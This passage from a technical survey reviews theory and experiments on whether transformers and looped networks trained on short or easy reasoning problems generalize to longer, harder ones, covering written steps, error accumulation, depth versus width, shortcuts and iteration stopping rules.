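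Joshi and colleagues also construct a class of rules that can run any program, given enough steps. The number of examples needed depends on the program's length and at most logarithmically on its running time. This is encouraging for easy-to-hard generalization, because the program that composes shuffles is as short for 200 shuffles as for 5.

### How much of the input a step needs

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, turn the first of the four conditions into a measure. The globality degree of a task is the smallest number of input tokens that give usable information about the answer, when the learner also knows how often each token occurs. Formally, it is the smallest *k* for which some set *S* of *k* positions satisfies

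*I*(*X*[*S*], *P*; *Y*) ≥ *n*⁻ᶜ

for a constant *c*. Here *n* is the input length, *X*[*S*] are the tokens at those positions, *P* is the count of each token, *Y* is the answer and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another.

The main example is a graph of 2*n* points that form either one ring or two rings of *n* points each. The model has to decide whether two marked points are connected. Any *n* − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least *n*. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 updates once *n* reached 7. For larger models, with up to 85 million parameters, the amount of training needed also rose steeply as *n* grew.

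Globality differs from serial depth. The parity of 32 out of 64 bits has a globality degree of 32, although a shallow circuit can compute it. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer trained from random weights can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as inputs grow. They prove one case where a growing degree prevents such learning, for graphs with one ring or three. The other half of the conjecture, that a constant degree is enough, fits poorly with the evidence on ordinary parity. The number of 1s determines the parity of a whole string, so that task has the lowest possible globality, yet training seldom succeeds on long strings.

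Writing out the intermediate steps lowers a task's globality degree. In the parity task, each running parity depends on only two earlier tokens. In the ring task, walking around the ring from one marked point has a globality degree of 3. Transformers learned both tasks when trained on labelled steps.

The learned steps did not always carry over to longer chains. In one test, a model trained on graph walks of 6 steps was perfect on walks of that length but failed on walks of 12. Every graph had 24 points, so longer questions cannot explain the failure. Abbe and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted to the number of steps.

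Their remedy is the inductive scratchpad, a format in which each step can use only the question and the latest state. They hide older states from attention and renumber the positions so that every state appears to come directly after the question. With this change, the model also solved the 12-step walks. On parity, models trained on up to 30 bits generalized to 50 or 55. On addition, models generalized from 10 digits to 18 with random blanks between the digits, and from 4 to 26 with a less natural format. The inductive scratchpad removes the dependence on the number of steps, but in these two tasks the question also gets longer, so the model still has to find the right bit or digit at unfamiliar positions. That may be why generalization on parity is still limited, even though there are only four cases to learn.

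### From two steps to hundreds

Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent can find a step that works on much longer chains than those in training. Each problem has one clause that gives a starting value, such as a = 2, and others that give actions, such as b = a + 3 and c = b + 4. Working modulo 6, the model writes b = 5 and then c = 3. In a harder version, each value is one of five places and each action is one of the 120 shuffles of those places, so the model follows a single object through the shuffles. This version is NC¹-complete, as is composing whole shuffles.

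The transformer has one layer and no position encodings. To write the next value, it has to find the clause with the next action and the clause with the current value, then apply the action. One-step problems first train the feed-forward network to apply actions. Two-step problems then train attention to find the two clauses, which both contain the name of the current variable.

For addition and other tasks in which exactly one action leads from any value to any other, a model trained on one and two steps is almost always right on chains of up to about *d*ᶜ steps. Here *d* is the number of different tokens, mostly variable names, and *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. The chain length is limited because some attention leaks to irrelevant clauses. If the fraction that leaks is ε after training on two steps, then at *L* steps it is at most about *L*/(*L* + 1/ε), ignoring constants. By this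 estimate, a leak of 0.1% can grow to 9% at 100 steps, and one of 1% can grow to 50%.

For shuffles, the leak stays larger and the theorem guarantees only a doubling of the length. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to distractors. Of the 120 shuffles, 24 move an object from one given place to another, so a wrong clause often leads to the right value, and training does little to discourage attention to it. Distractors cannot fully explain their experiments, because a wrong clause leads to the right value almost as often with addition modulo 6 (one time in six) as with shuffles (one time in five). The proof also suggests another cause. With shuffles, the feed-forward network comes to rely much more on the action than on the current value, which makes it harder to keep attention balanced between the two clauses.

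Self-training lets the model solve longer problems. In each round, the current model labels problems twice as long as those it last trained on, then trains on those labels. Training at lengths 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 128 is enough for chains of 256 steps. After a number of rounds proportional to log *d*, the model can solve the longest chains the task allows, which use each variable name once. The labels are reliable because every round leaves the model almost perfect at twice its training length. Each round adjusts only the attention, so the model learns to ignore a larger number of irrelevant clauses while its rule for applying actions stays the same.

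In the experiments, models trained on five-step problems had to write whole chains themselves. The addition model was nearly perfect on problems of up to 160 steps, but the shuffle model worked only on modestly longer problems than those it was trained on. After further rounds of training on its own labels at 10, 20 and 40 steps, the shuffle model was also nearly perfect at 160.

This is strong theoretical support for easy-to-hard generalization, because people have to label only the short problems. But the setting makes it unusually easy to find a step's inputs, since every clause names its variable and the model never has to locate the 180th shuffle by counting. The proof also assumes a very large vocabulary and trains only 2 of the 25 blocks of the attention matrix. It covers the accuracy of each step when all earlier steps are correct, so a guarantee for a whole chain the model writes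 itself requires an error per step well below 1/*L*.

### How errors add up

Wies and colleagues point out that the chance of an error anywhere in a chain is at most the sum of the error rates of its steps. If each step has the same error rate *p* and errors are independent, the share of fully correct chains is (1 − *p*)ᵀ:

| Error per step | 5 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
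| 1% | 95% | 61% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.95% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Tests on easy instances hardly reveal the difference. A model that gets 95% of five-step problems right will get only 13% of 200-step chains right. In parity, a second error cancels the first, so the final answer can be right even when steps in the chain are wrong. With an error rate of 1% per step, the answer after 200 steps is right 51% of the time, barely better than guessing.

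If a model checks each step, catches 90% of its errors and redoes those steps, an error rate of 1% per step falls to about 0.1%, and the share of correct 200-step chains rises from 13% to 82%. Taking the majority of three independent attempts at every step reduces the error rate from 1% to 0.03%, so that 94% of the chains are correct. But a majority vote among the final answers of three finished parity chains would be right only about 51% of the time.

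Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, prove a guarantee for this kind of vote. They train several models on random resamples of the same set of chains and let them vote on every token. The vote works because most of the models are right at each step, even if every model makes a mistake somewhere in the chain. For 200 steps and a 5% chance of failure, 13 models are enough. The number of training chains required does not grow with *T*, whereas for some classes of rules, a single model that fits all the training chains may require a number of chains that grows as log *T*.

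If all the models make the same mistake, neither a vote nor a second attempt helps. A model that fetches the wrong bit on strings longer than those in training will probably do so again, and so will other models trained on the same short strings. The voting theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the test chains resemble the training chains.

Backtracking, in which a model returns to an earlier step and continues from there, works only if the model detects an error. An error in solving an equation shows up when the model substitutes the solution back in. But a wrong running parity doesn't contradict any later step, so the model has to recompute the steps to find it. Backtracking also lengthens the text and adds irrelevant tokens that attention must filter out.

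When a model trains on chains it writes itself, errors in early steps also spoil the training signal for later ones. Kim and Suzuki add a filter that runs each step on random unlabelled strings. If the outputs are nearly all the same, the step cannot yet be computing a parity, and the filter blocks the steps that build on it. The model then learns the tree one level at a time, in log₂ *k* updates for *k* relevant bits, or five updates for 32 bits. In their experiments, a model trained with neither the filter nor teacher forcing never learned to predict the answer. The filter would miss a step that computed the parity of the wrong two bits, because that step's outputs would also vary.

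### When only the answer counts

Even with the filter, Kim and Suzuki's training uses the correct label for every step. The other positive results for gradient descent also start from labelled steps, and only Huang and colleagues' self-training replaces these, in later rounds, with steps the model generates. When training uses only final answers, most of the theorems are negative results.

Joshi and colleagues show that the obstacle can be computation rather than data. In their example, the next bit is 1 if a weighted sum of the last *d* bits reaches a threshold. About *d*² examples that give the final answer but not the steps contain enough information to learn the rule, however long the chain is. But if constant-depth threshold circuits are hard to learn, as several cryptographic assumptions imply, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the rule from such examples. When the examples include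 the steps, linear programming finds suitable weights quickly.

Letting a model write intermediate tokens does not solve this by itself. Abbe and colleagues prove that a transformer trained from random weights still fails to learn to tell whether a graph has one ring or three if it can write intermediate tokens but training scores only the final answer. In parity, for example, a model that writes random running parities gets the final answer right half the time, so the score gives almost no information about which steps were correct.

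These negative results do not cover models that have already learned from text with worked solutions. Such a model may sometimes write a correct chain, and rewarding correct answers can then make that chain more likely. The results also do not cover training that includes easy instances. The answer to a one-step problem is the step itself, so final answers to the easiest problems already serve as step labels. Training that begins with one shuffle and gradually adds more could therefore succeed without separate step labels. Subset parity with a fixed hidden subset has no such easy instances.

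A correct final answer is also weak evidence that a method will work on harder problems. Abbe and colleagues' transformer was over 80% accurate at judging whether two points were connected in random graphs with 24 points and 24 edges. Their tests suggest it relied on shortcuts, such as counting the edges at each point. Scoring only the answers would reward counting edges, which is useless on rings because every point has the same number of edges.

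## Training experiments with and without reasoning steps

The most controlled evidence about which solutions training finds comes from small transformers trained from scratch on a single synthetic task. Most of these experiments test a model at lengths that also appeared in training. They show what a model of a given depth can learn from plenty of correctly labeled hard examples, so they do not test easy-to-hard generalization. A few others test on instances longer or more deeply nested than any in training.

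### Extra labels and extra computation

Li and colleagues trained transformers on four tasks under three conditions, which the parity of 0110 can illustrate. With answers only, training scores just the final answer, 0. With extra labels, the model must also output the parity so far at each bit (0, 1, 0, 0), but it never receives these outputs as input. With written steps, it writes the same four values after the problem and receives each one as input before it writes the next.

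The extra-labels condition is needed because written steps give the model more forward passes and also give training more information: 20 partial results for a sequence of 20 shuffles instead of one answer. Extra labels supply the same information without the extra passes. The benefit comes from the information if extra labels help as much as written steps do, and from writing results down and reading them if written steps help much more.

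Each model had a width of 512 and eight attention heads, and the number of layers varied. Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each input length. Each model received a million updates, and every update used 64 new problems, so memorizing the training problems could not help.

On sequences of shuffles of five objects, models without written steps mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing one of five digits. Even providing a label for every partial result usually did not help. With written steps, models with few layers solved the task. Written steps also gave the best results on iterated squaring and on circuit evaluation, where the model wrote the type, inputs and output of each gate. In both tasks, the advantage was largest for models with few layers.

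The fourth task, adding numbers modulo 7, is a control because constant-depth threshold circuits can do it. As expected, models with few layers learned it from extra labels at moderate lengths. Models trained with written steps still did much better on long inputs, and lack of depth cannot explain that difference. Written steps also make each label easier to learn, because it depends on only the previous sum and one new number instead of on every number so far. The extra-labels condition therefore provides the same amount of information as written steps, but in a form that is harder to use.

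Iterated squaring has a similar problem. The task is to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by *p*. Starting from 2 with *p* = 11, the results are 4, 5, 3, 9 and then 4 again. Cryptographers conjecture that no parallel method is much faster than squaring step by step, but the conjecture applies only when *p* is the product of two suitably large primes. Li and colleagues used single primes below 1,000, which they acknowledge do not meet this condition. With such small primes the results soon repeat in a cycle, so a shallow circuit could count the squarings and look up the answer. If a model fails this task without written steps, that shows only that training did not find such a solution.

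At each step, Li and colleagues gave the model the correct earlier steps, and they counted a chain as right only if the model predicted every step correctly. This method slightly underestimates accuracy with written steps, because a model can sometimes reach the right answer through a wrong step.

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how much written steps help on tasks that need no extra depth. In more than 200,000 training runs, they searched for the smallest training set that let a model learn each task under the same three conditions. To learn to add 30 numbers modulo 5, a six-layer transformer needed 34 sequences with written steps and 20,800 with extra labels. With answers only, it did not learn the task even from 16 million sequences. The 34 sequences contain about 1,000 steps, and each step is one of only 25 possible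 additions, which helps explain why so few sequences are enough. This task is in TC⁰, yet written steps reduced the number of sequences needed 600-fold compared with extra labels, so a large gain from written steps does not by itself show that a model lacked depth.

He and colleagues tested models that had already learned to write reasoning steps. Their four-layer transformers correctly composed sequences of 8 to 128 group elements at every length. When the team erased the steps just before the answer, accuracy fell to chance for every group tested, including those for which shallow circuits can do better than chance. For those groups, the drop shows only that the model had not learned to answer without its steps. Models trained to write fewer than one step per element also failed. In principle, a step could combine two new elements and halve the number of steps, so this failure may also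 be a limit of training.

### What extra layers and extra width achieve

Merrill and Sabharwal measured how the longest sequence a model can learn depends on its depth and width. The models composed elements of A₅, the even shuffles of five objects, with a label at every position and no written steps. One series of models had a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers, and the other had 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. Each model trained on 100 million sequences. The main text gives sequence lengths of up to 1,024, but the appendix lists maximum training lengths of 128 or 512.

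They defined *n* as the last position at which a model was at least 95% accurate, and took the best of several runs. For depth *d* and width *w*, the fitted lines are

*d* = 4.8 log₂ *n* − 15.8

*n* = 7.2 log₂ *w* − 41.7

and they explain 93% and 98% of the variation. Doubling the length raises log₂ *n* by 1, so it takes about five more layers. Doubling the width raises log₂ *w* by 1, so it adds only about seven positions. The table uses the first line to find the length that each depth reaches, and the second to find the width at which a six-layer model would reach the same length.

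| Layers, at width 512 | Length reached | Width needed with six layers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 | about 500 |
| 12 | 55 | about 11,000 |
| 18 | 132 | about 18 million |
| 24 | 313 | about 700 trillion |

Depth has an even larger advantage if we count weights, because the number of weights in the layers grows in proportion to depth but to the square of width. Going from 6 to 12 layers doubles the number of weights and extends the length from 23 to 55, while going from width 512 to 1,024 quadruples the number of weights and extends the length only to 30.

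The widths in the last three rows are extrapolations, because the widest model had a width of 1,024. The line for width is based on only four widths and on lengths between about 9 and 30, so it is weak evidence far beyond that range. But it agrees with the theory that width must grow faster than any polynomial to replace depth.

The fits also show that the pairwise construction is far from the best possible. With 24 layers, it can complete four rounds and cover 16 shuffles, but the trained models of that depth handled about 300. If the trend continued, 32 layers would handle about 1,000 shuffles, compared with 64 for the construction. The construction therefore probably underestimates how many shuffles a model can handle, at least when the model uses all its layers for this one task.

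Merrill and Sabharwal could not train models on long sequences from the start. They had to begin with sequences of 2 elements and keep doubling the length. They suspect that while a model still gets the early positions wrong, the later ones add mostly noise to the gradient. Li and colleagues trained each model directly at its final length, so some of their models' failures without written steps may have come from the training schedule rather than from too few layers.

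More training of the same kind does not necessarily help. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), a standard transformer trained eight times as long as the basic version still did no better than guessing on sequences of more than 8 shuffles. A model of the same size with an added feedback path, which learned from that transformer's internal states, solved every sequence of up to 12 shuffles and half of those with 16. The feedback model also failed on sequences longer than those it was trained on.

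### Layers needed on tasks with shallow solutions

If lack of depth were the main obstacle, tasks with constant-depth solutions should need fewer layers than tasks without them. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 state-tracking tasks. Each sequence had 100 tokens, with a label at every position. For each task, at least one model was over 99% accurate on new sequences of that length. The table gives the fewest layers at which the best of 20 runs passed 99%.

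| Task | Possible states | Constant-depth solution | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even shuffles of four objects | 12 | Yes | 10 |
| All shuffles of four objects | 24 | Yes | 13 |
| Even shuffles of five objects | 60 | Only if TC⁰ = NC¹ | 7 |
| All shuffles of five objects | 120 | Only if TC⁰ = NC¹ | 13 |

Models needed as many layers for shuffles of four objects as for shuffles of five, and the fewest for even shuffles of five. This doesn't contradict the theory, which concerns how the required depth grows with sequence length, because all these sequences had 100 tokens. But it means that the number of layers a model needs at one length doesn't show whether a constant-depth solution exists. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger groups may be easier to learn because each label contains more information.

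The number of layers needed also depends on the experimental design. According to Merrill and Sabharwal's fit, composing 100 elements of A₅ takes 16 layers, more than twice the 7 in the table. Liu and colleagues built their A₅ sequences from only three shuffles and averaged accuracy over all positions, including the easy early ones.

Taking the best of 20 runs hides how unreliable training was. When four-layer models were trained on parity, the best run reached 100% accuracy, but the median was 81%. Even several failed runs are therefore poor evidence that a model has too few layers.

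Extra layers can help training even where a constant-depth solution exists. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) compares three-layer and five-layer transformers with the same number of parameters, about 6.3 million. The models had to track a sequence of rotations and reflections of a square, which threshold circuits can do in constant depth. Over the first 100 positions, the five-layer models were 78% to 88% accurate and the three-layer models were 35% to 40% accurate. None of the six models fully solved the task, and the extra layers only modestly lengthened the stretch tracked without error.

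### Shortcuts that fail outside the training distribution

Liu and colleagues use the word "shortcut" for any solution with far fewer layers than the task has steps. A shortcut can be right on every input, like the pairwise method for shuffles, but the shortcuts that models learn in training are often right only on inputs like those in the training data.

For parity, the shortcut is the memorized list of odd counts described earlier. A random string of 100 bits almost never has more than 70 ones. When Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of 1s in the test strings, accuracy fell, and the errors were concentrated on counts that are rare in random strings. Changing the proportion of 1s does not make parity require a deeper computation, so these models did not fail for lack of layers. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, maintained perfect accuracy when the proportion changed.

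Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training, partly because the positions were unfamiliar. When the team shifted the position numbers at random during training, so that they covered all the numbers used in the test, accuracy improved but was still not perfect. With written steps and attention that favours recent tokens, the model updated the parity one bit at a time and remained accurate both on longer strings and on strings with unusual proportions of 1s.

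*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) trained four-layer transformers to sort lists, then switched off attention layers to see which ones each model needed. Some models sorted lists of the training lengths with only the first layer, but sorting longer lists took at least two. The initial weights influenced whether training found the one-layer solution or the deeper one. When layers 2 to 4 started with smaller weights, 14 models came to rely on the first layer alone. All the models had enough layers for the deeper solution, which generalizes, but sorting lists of the training lengths did not require it.

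### Tests on longer and more deeply nested inputs

Transformers trained with written steps do not always generalize to longer sequences. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that, with written steps, transformers could learn some of these tasks at a fixed length from a few dozen sequences. But on sequences twice as long as the longest in training, the transformers did no better than guessing in any of the three conditions, including the one with written steps. Recurrent networks trained with extra labels were nearly perfect in most settings.

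One likely reason is how the transformers represent positions. They follow the design of GPT-2, an early language model, which by default learns a separate vector for each position. Vectors for positions beyond the training length are never trained, so a model that has learned the right step may still be unable to find the inputs to that step.

That explanation is incomplete, because even within the training range, the models reused little of what they learned at one length when learning another. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the data one model needs to learn all lengths from 2 to 10 with the total that nine separate models need to learn one length each. If a model reused the same step at every length, the single model would need far less data than the nine combined. For addition modulo 5 with written steps, the single transformer needed about 3.6 times as much. Shuffles of five objects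 showed the same pattern.

These failures fit the learning theory's condition that a model must be able to find a step's inputs in new places. Attention that favours recent tokens helped Liu and colleagues' parity models do this, and models could find inputs by variable name in Huang and colleagues' addition problems. Both results show that transformers can transfer a learned step to longer problems if the format makes its inputs easy to find.

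In an earlier study, *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues investigated whether depth alone improves generalization in models pretrained on ordinary text. They built language models with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. Adding layers normally adds parameters, so within each size they narrowed the feed-forward networks as they added layers. After pretraining, they trained the models further on tasks such as translating sentences into logical formulas, then tested them on new combinations of familiar words and structures.

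Petty and colleagues found that deeper models generalized better, even when they compared models that predicted text equally well. But most of the gain came from the first few layers. On three of the four tasks, accuracy levelled off between two and six layers, whatever the size of the model. Since running time also grows with depth, they recommended shallower models than usual for a given number of parameters.

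The formula task also directly tested transfer from easy to hard problems, using clauses nested more deeply than any in training. Even the largest deep models consistently failed on these new structures, and adding layers made no meaningful difference. Depth helped mainly with familiar words in new roles, such as "hedgehog" as the object of a sentence when it had appeared only as a subject in training. Too little depth may still have contributed to the failures on nesting, but since adding layers did not reduce them, it is more likely that the models did not learn a rule that applies at every level of nesting.

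## Experiments that train on easy puzzles and run more iterations on hard ones

A network that applies the same block of layers repeatedly can run for more iterations on a hard puzzle than it did in training. Researchers can therefore train it on easy puzzles and increase its depth at test time without changing any weights. If it still fails after enough iterations, the cause is something other than a lack of depth. In most of these experiments, extra iterations let the network solve some puzzles harder than any in training, but beyond a certain difficulty, more iterations do not help.

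### Running parities, mazes and chess

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) chose three tasks that later studies reused: computing the running parity at every position of a bit string, finding the path through a maze, and finding the best move in a chess puzzle. They used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines a position only with its neighbours. They compared networks that repeated a block of four layers with networks that had separate weights in every layer.

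After training on 32-bit strings, 44-layer networks did poorly on 40-bit strings, solving 31% with a repeated block and 25% with separate layers. With more iterations, networks with a repeated block solved over 90% of the 40-bit strings. Networks with 132, 264 and 528 separate layers fitted the training strings but never solved more than 53% of the 40-bit strings, and the deepest was not the best. A lack of depth cannot explain that failure, since 528 layers are more than enough for 40 bits. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that sharing weights pushes training toward a step that makes progress each time the network repeats it.

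Running too many iterations can make the answers worse. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem overthinking and proposes two remedies. The first, recall, feeds the original puzzle into the block again at every iteration, so that the network can restore information it has lost or distorted. The second, progressive training, runs the network for a random number of iterations, then trains it to improve the result over a random number of further iterations. This discourages behaviour that works only at a particular iteration, such as the fifth.

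Networks with both remedies, trained on 32-bit strings with at most 30 iterations, solved 97% of 512-bit strings when run for about 200 iterations. Networks without recall solved almost none. Among networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes, those with both remedies solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes, those with recall alone solved 83%, and those without recall failed. When run for 2,000 iterations, the best networks solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201 × 201, and 20 of the 26 failures had only one wrong pixel.

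The 512-bit strings clearly required extra depth. The last running parity depends on the first bit, but information moves at most one position per layer. With five layers per iteration, it takes about 100 iterations to cross the string, so no weights could have made the network reliable with the 30 iterations used in training. This limit arises because each convolutional layer combines only neighboring positions. A transformer can compute parity in two layers, as the section on parity explained.

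### Why recall helps

Suppose the network's internal state is a single number and each iteration halves it. The state approaches 0 wherever it starts, and no longer depends on the puzzle. Now suppose each iteration halves the state and then adds the input, 3. Starting from 0, the state becomes 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, approaching 6. An iteration leaves 6 unchanged, because half of 6 plus 3 is 6, so 6 is called a fixed point. With recall, the fixed point depends on the input, so it can encode the answer.

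*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) proves a general version of this. Without recall, for almost all settings of the weights, the fixed points are isolated and do not depend on the input. The input can only determine which fixed point the state reaches, and this is hard to learn. If a fixed point attracts nearby states, the input's effect on the final state shrinks exponentially with the number of iterations, and so does the training signal from that effect. If a fixed point repels nearby states, the network will almost never reach it.

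Labovich also shows that recall works more reliably if the network normalizes its state after every iteration. With suitable weights, the network then has fixed points that attract nearby states and vary smoothly with the input, and its gradients stay stable. In tests on running parities, where the strings grew from 32 to 512 bits, every network without recall scored 0%.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether a network's answer depends on the puzzle or on its earlier internal state. They ran a network on one maze for 50 iterations, then transferred its internal state to a run on another maze. With recall, the network moved to the solution of the new maze. It also recovered after they replaced its state with zeros. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (2022) reports that networks whose final behaviour does not depend on the starting state generalize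 better to harder problems. Training changes that strengthened this property improved generalization, and changes that weakened it made generalization worse.

A network can give the right answer while its state is still changing. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, found that the state of one such maze network sometimes alternated between two points, or between two loops, while the network output the correct path. A rule that waits for the state to settle would never stop the network in these cases.

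### Harder puzzles of the same size

Viakhirev and colleagues asked when extra iterations help if the input stays the same size. Alongside the reachability and addition tasks described earlier, they used Sudoku grids with 20% to 70% of the cells empty. They trained the networks on grids with up to half the cells empty, using 800 examples per difficulty level and 16 iterations, then tested them with up to 128 iterations.

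The team classified each trained network as settling, marginal or drifting, depending on whether repeated iterations shrink small differences between states, leave them about the same or make them grow. To encourage settling, they added a training penalty on the size of the last update, which pushes the final state toward a fixed point. The table shows accuracy on the first level harder than any in training, and the largest loss from extra iterations at any level.

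| Task | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 19% at 16 iterations, 34% with more | 1% at 16 iterations, 3% with more |
| Reachability | 92%, with no loss by 128 iterations | 97%, with a loss of up to 37 points by 128 iterations |
| Addition with long carries (a simpler network) | 88%, with no loss | 12%, with a loss of over 80 points |

The reachability result shows only that extra iterations do no harm. The hardest graphs need 12 rounds of search, fewer than the 16 iterations used in training, so the network already had enough depth.

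The Sudoku gain is real but hard to interpret. Only 6% of the grids at the first unseen level have a single solution, so the team accepted any valid completion. Most of the successes were therefore on grids with several valid solutions. Completing such a grid is partly a different skill from deducing a unique solution, so this level is not simply a longer version of the training task.

Settling protects an answer because, once the total distance the state has yet to move is smaller than its distance from any state that gives a different answer, further iterations cannot change the answer. Viakhirev and colleagues found this protection in practice. Of the 164 networks that had learned their tasks, 17 were settling, and none of these lost more than 0.4 percentage points with extra iterations. In contrast, 30% of the marginal networks and 22% of the drifting ones lost more than 10 points.

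But a network can settle on a wrong answer. When the team removed the connections between cells in the same row, column or box, the network settled more strongly than any other version and solved no puzzles. The networks also failed completely on graphs with more nodes than those in training. Settling makes it safe to run more iterations, but the repeated step must also solve the problem and work on inputs of the new size.

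### Longer sequences of swaps

In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested transformers on permutation composition, where each shuffle was a single swap. Five people each hold a ball of a different colour, two people at a time swap balls, and the model must work out who ends up with which ball. The models were trained on sequences of 2 to 10 swaps, with labels only for the final arrangement. Models with shared layers ran one iteration per swap. The table gives the percentage of sequences for which each model got all five colours right. A random guess among the 120 possible arrangements would be right 0.8% of the time.

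| Model | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| One shared layer, width 128 | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Seven separate layers, width 128 | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Four shared layers, width 256 | 99.4% | 35.1% |
| Twelve separate layers, width 256 | 38.1% | 0.0% |

The first two models use about the same amount of computation on the training sequences, but the other two use different amounts. At 30 swaps, the model with four shared layers runs 120 layers in total, while the other runs 12. All four models score close to zero on 40 to 80 swaps.

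The 12-layer model more likely failed because it trained on no more than ten swaps than because it had too few layers. According to Merrill and Sabharwal's fit, 12-layer transformers of width 512 can learn to compose about 55 shuffles if they train on sequences of that length. Too little depth is also unlikely to explain why the shared model fails on the longest sequences, where it runs at least 160 layers.

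The input format mattered at least as much. The results above use one token per swap and no position encodings. With standard position encodings, the single shared layer's accuracy on 11 to 19 swaps fell from 90.6% to 18.0%. When each swap was also written as a short sentence, accuracy fell to 0.3%. The format does not affect the number of iterations, so these drops fit the learning theory's condition that a model must be able to find a step's inputs in new places.

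On puzzles with 20 to 40 swaps, running the model for somewhat more iterations helped. A medium-sized model's accuracy rose from 20.0% to 29.4% with 25% more iterations than swaps, but was only 24.4% with three times as many iterations as swaps.

### Chains of facts

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that require a model to combine facts stored in its weights. For example, naming the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" takes two steps, or hops, because the model must recall that the performer is John Lennon and then recall his spouse. A standard transformer may store the second fact only in its early layers, so the later layers cannot use it after the first hop. A looped model can use the same stored facts in every iteration.

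Sharing weights can improve generalization even without adding depth. Some two-hop questions used only facts that had appeared on their own in training, never as part of a two-hop question. A standard eight-layer transformer never learned to answer them, but a four-layer block run twice did after long training.

For longer chains, the team used 200 artificial entities and 10 relations. They added a hop to the training questions whenever a model's accuracy reached 95%. A four-layer block trained with eight iterations learned to answer questions of up to 16 hops, and could then answer questions of up to 24 hops when it ran for more iterations. Without the extra iterations, it did poorly on questions longer than those in training. Models trained with four iterations or fewer did not improve when run for more iterations.

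Kohli and colleagues also trained standard transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers. These learned longer chains than a four-layer transformer, but shorter ones than looped models of the same total depth. None generalized to chains longer than those in training.

An earlier version of the experiment seemed to show much stronger generalization, from 40 hops to 80. To check this, the team replaced internal vectors one at a time and measured the effect on the answer. Only the last few relations affected it much. Different entities could lead to the same next entity in that version, so the final relations almost determined the answer. In the corrected version, each relation is a permutation of the 200 entities. Two different starting points therefore never lead to the same place, and the model has to follow the whole chain.

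### Training and stopping the iterations

Recall did not prevent overthinking in these chains of facts. With more iterations, the right answer's lead over the model's next best answer rose to a peak and then declined. The peak was lower for longer chains, so they were more vulnerable to extra iterations. The decline was slower when the number of iterations varied randomly between two and eight during training.

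Random iteration counts also let the models learn longer chains during training. But when Kohli and colleagues trained all models on the same questions, with at most 12 hops, models trained with random counts and models trained with a fixed count of eight both solved questions with up to 19 hops. So random counts helped mainly by letting the models learn from harder questions.

A model could avoid overthinking by stopping at the right time. One common rule is to stop when the output barely changes from one iteration to the next. Kohli and colleagues found that this rule often stopped the model too early, because an output can stay nearly the same while several answers remain plausible. They got better results by also requiring the model to be confident in one answer.

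Learned stopping rules can fail on harder problems. Chen trained models to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph, using paths of one to five edges. One model learned when to stop, with a penalty for each extra iteration. It averaged about 3 iterations on one-edge paths and only about 4.5 on paths of 8 to 12 edges, where it did no better than guessing.

In Chen's main model, the designer sets the number of iterations, and information can cross only one edge per iteration. Longer paths therefore need more iterations, and accuracy stayed at chance until the number of iterations reached the path length. With enough iterations, the model solved paths of up to 8 edges but was at chance on 10. A fixed-depth transformer reached 77% on 6 edges and fell to chance on 8. Doubling the looped model's width raised its accuracy on 10 edges to 84%, so its earlier failure there was not due to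 too few iterations.

Training the model to give the final answer after every iteration made transfer worse. Models trained this way were 65% to 70% accurate on 12-edge paths after one iteration, although information from the starting point cannot travel that far in one iteration. They had probably learned to guess from clues such as the number of edges in the graph. On 10-edge paths they did no better than chance, even with enough iterations. The labelled steps described earlier, which did help, are different because their labels are intermediate results that a model can compute at each step.

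*DART* (Tran, Phung and colleagues, 2026) shows that extra iterations can fail in two ways that need different remedies. On hard chess puzzles, a network with recall reached 80.8% accuracy after 30 iterations but only 0.9% after 50. In a sample of 512 puzzles, it found the right move at some point in 85% of them but had lost all of these answers by the end. Progressive training prevented this, and accuracy after 50 iterations was 83.5%.

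On mazes, some networks never learned a step that worked at larger sizes. After ordinary training on 9 × 9 mazes, one network solved nearly all 31 × 31 mazes, but another, trained the same way from a different random start, solved only 48%. Progressive training hardly changed the average, which was about 75%. The paper's own method, DART, slightly blurs the correct answers and trains a second network to tell the blurred answers from the first network's outputs. The first network learns to produce outputs that the second cannot distinguish from the blurred answers. This raised accuracy on the larger mazes to 99.9%. Label smoothing, a standard technique that only makes the targets less certain, gave 98.2%, so most of the gain did not require the second network.

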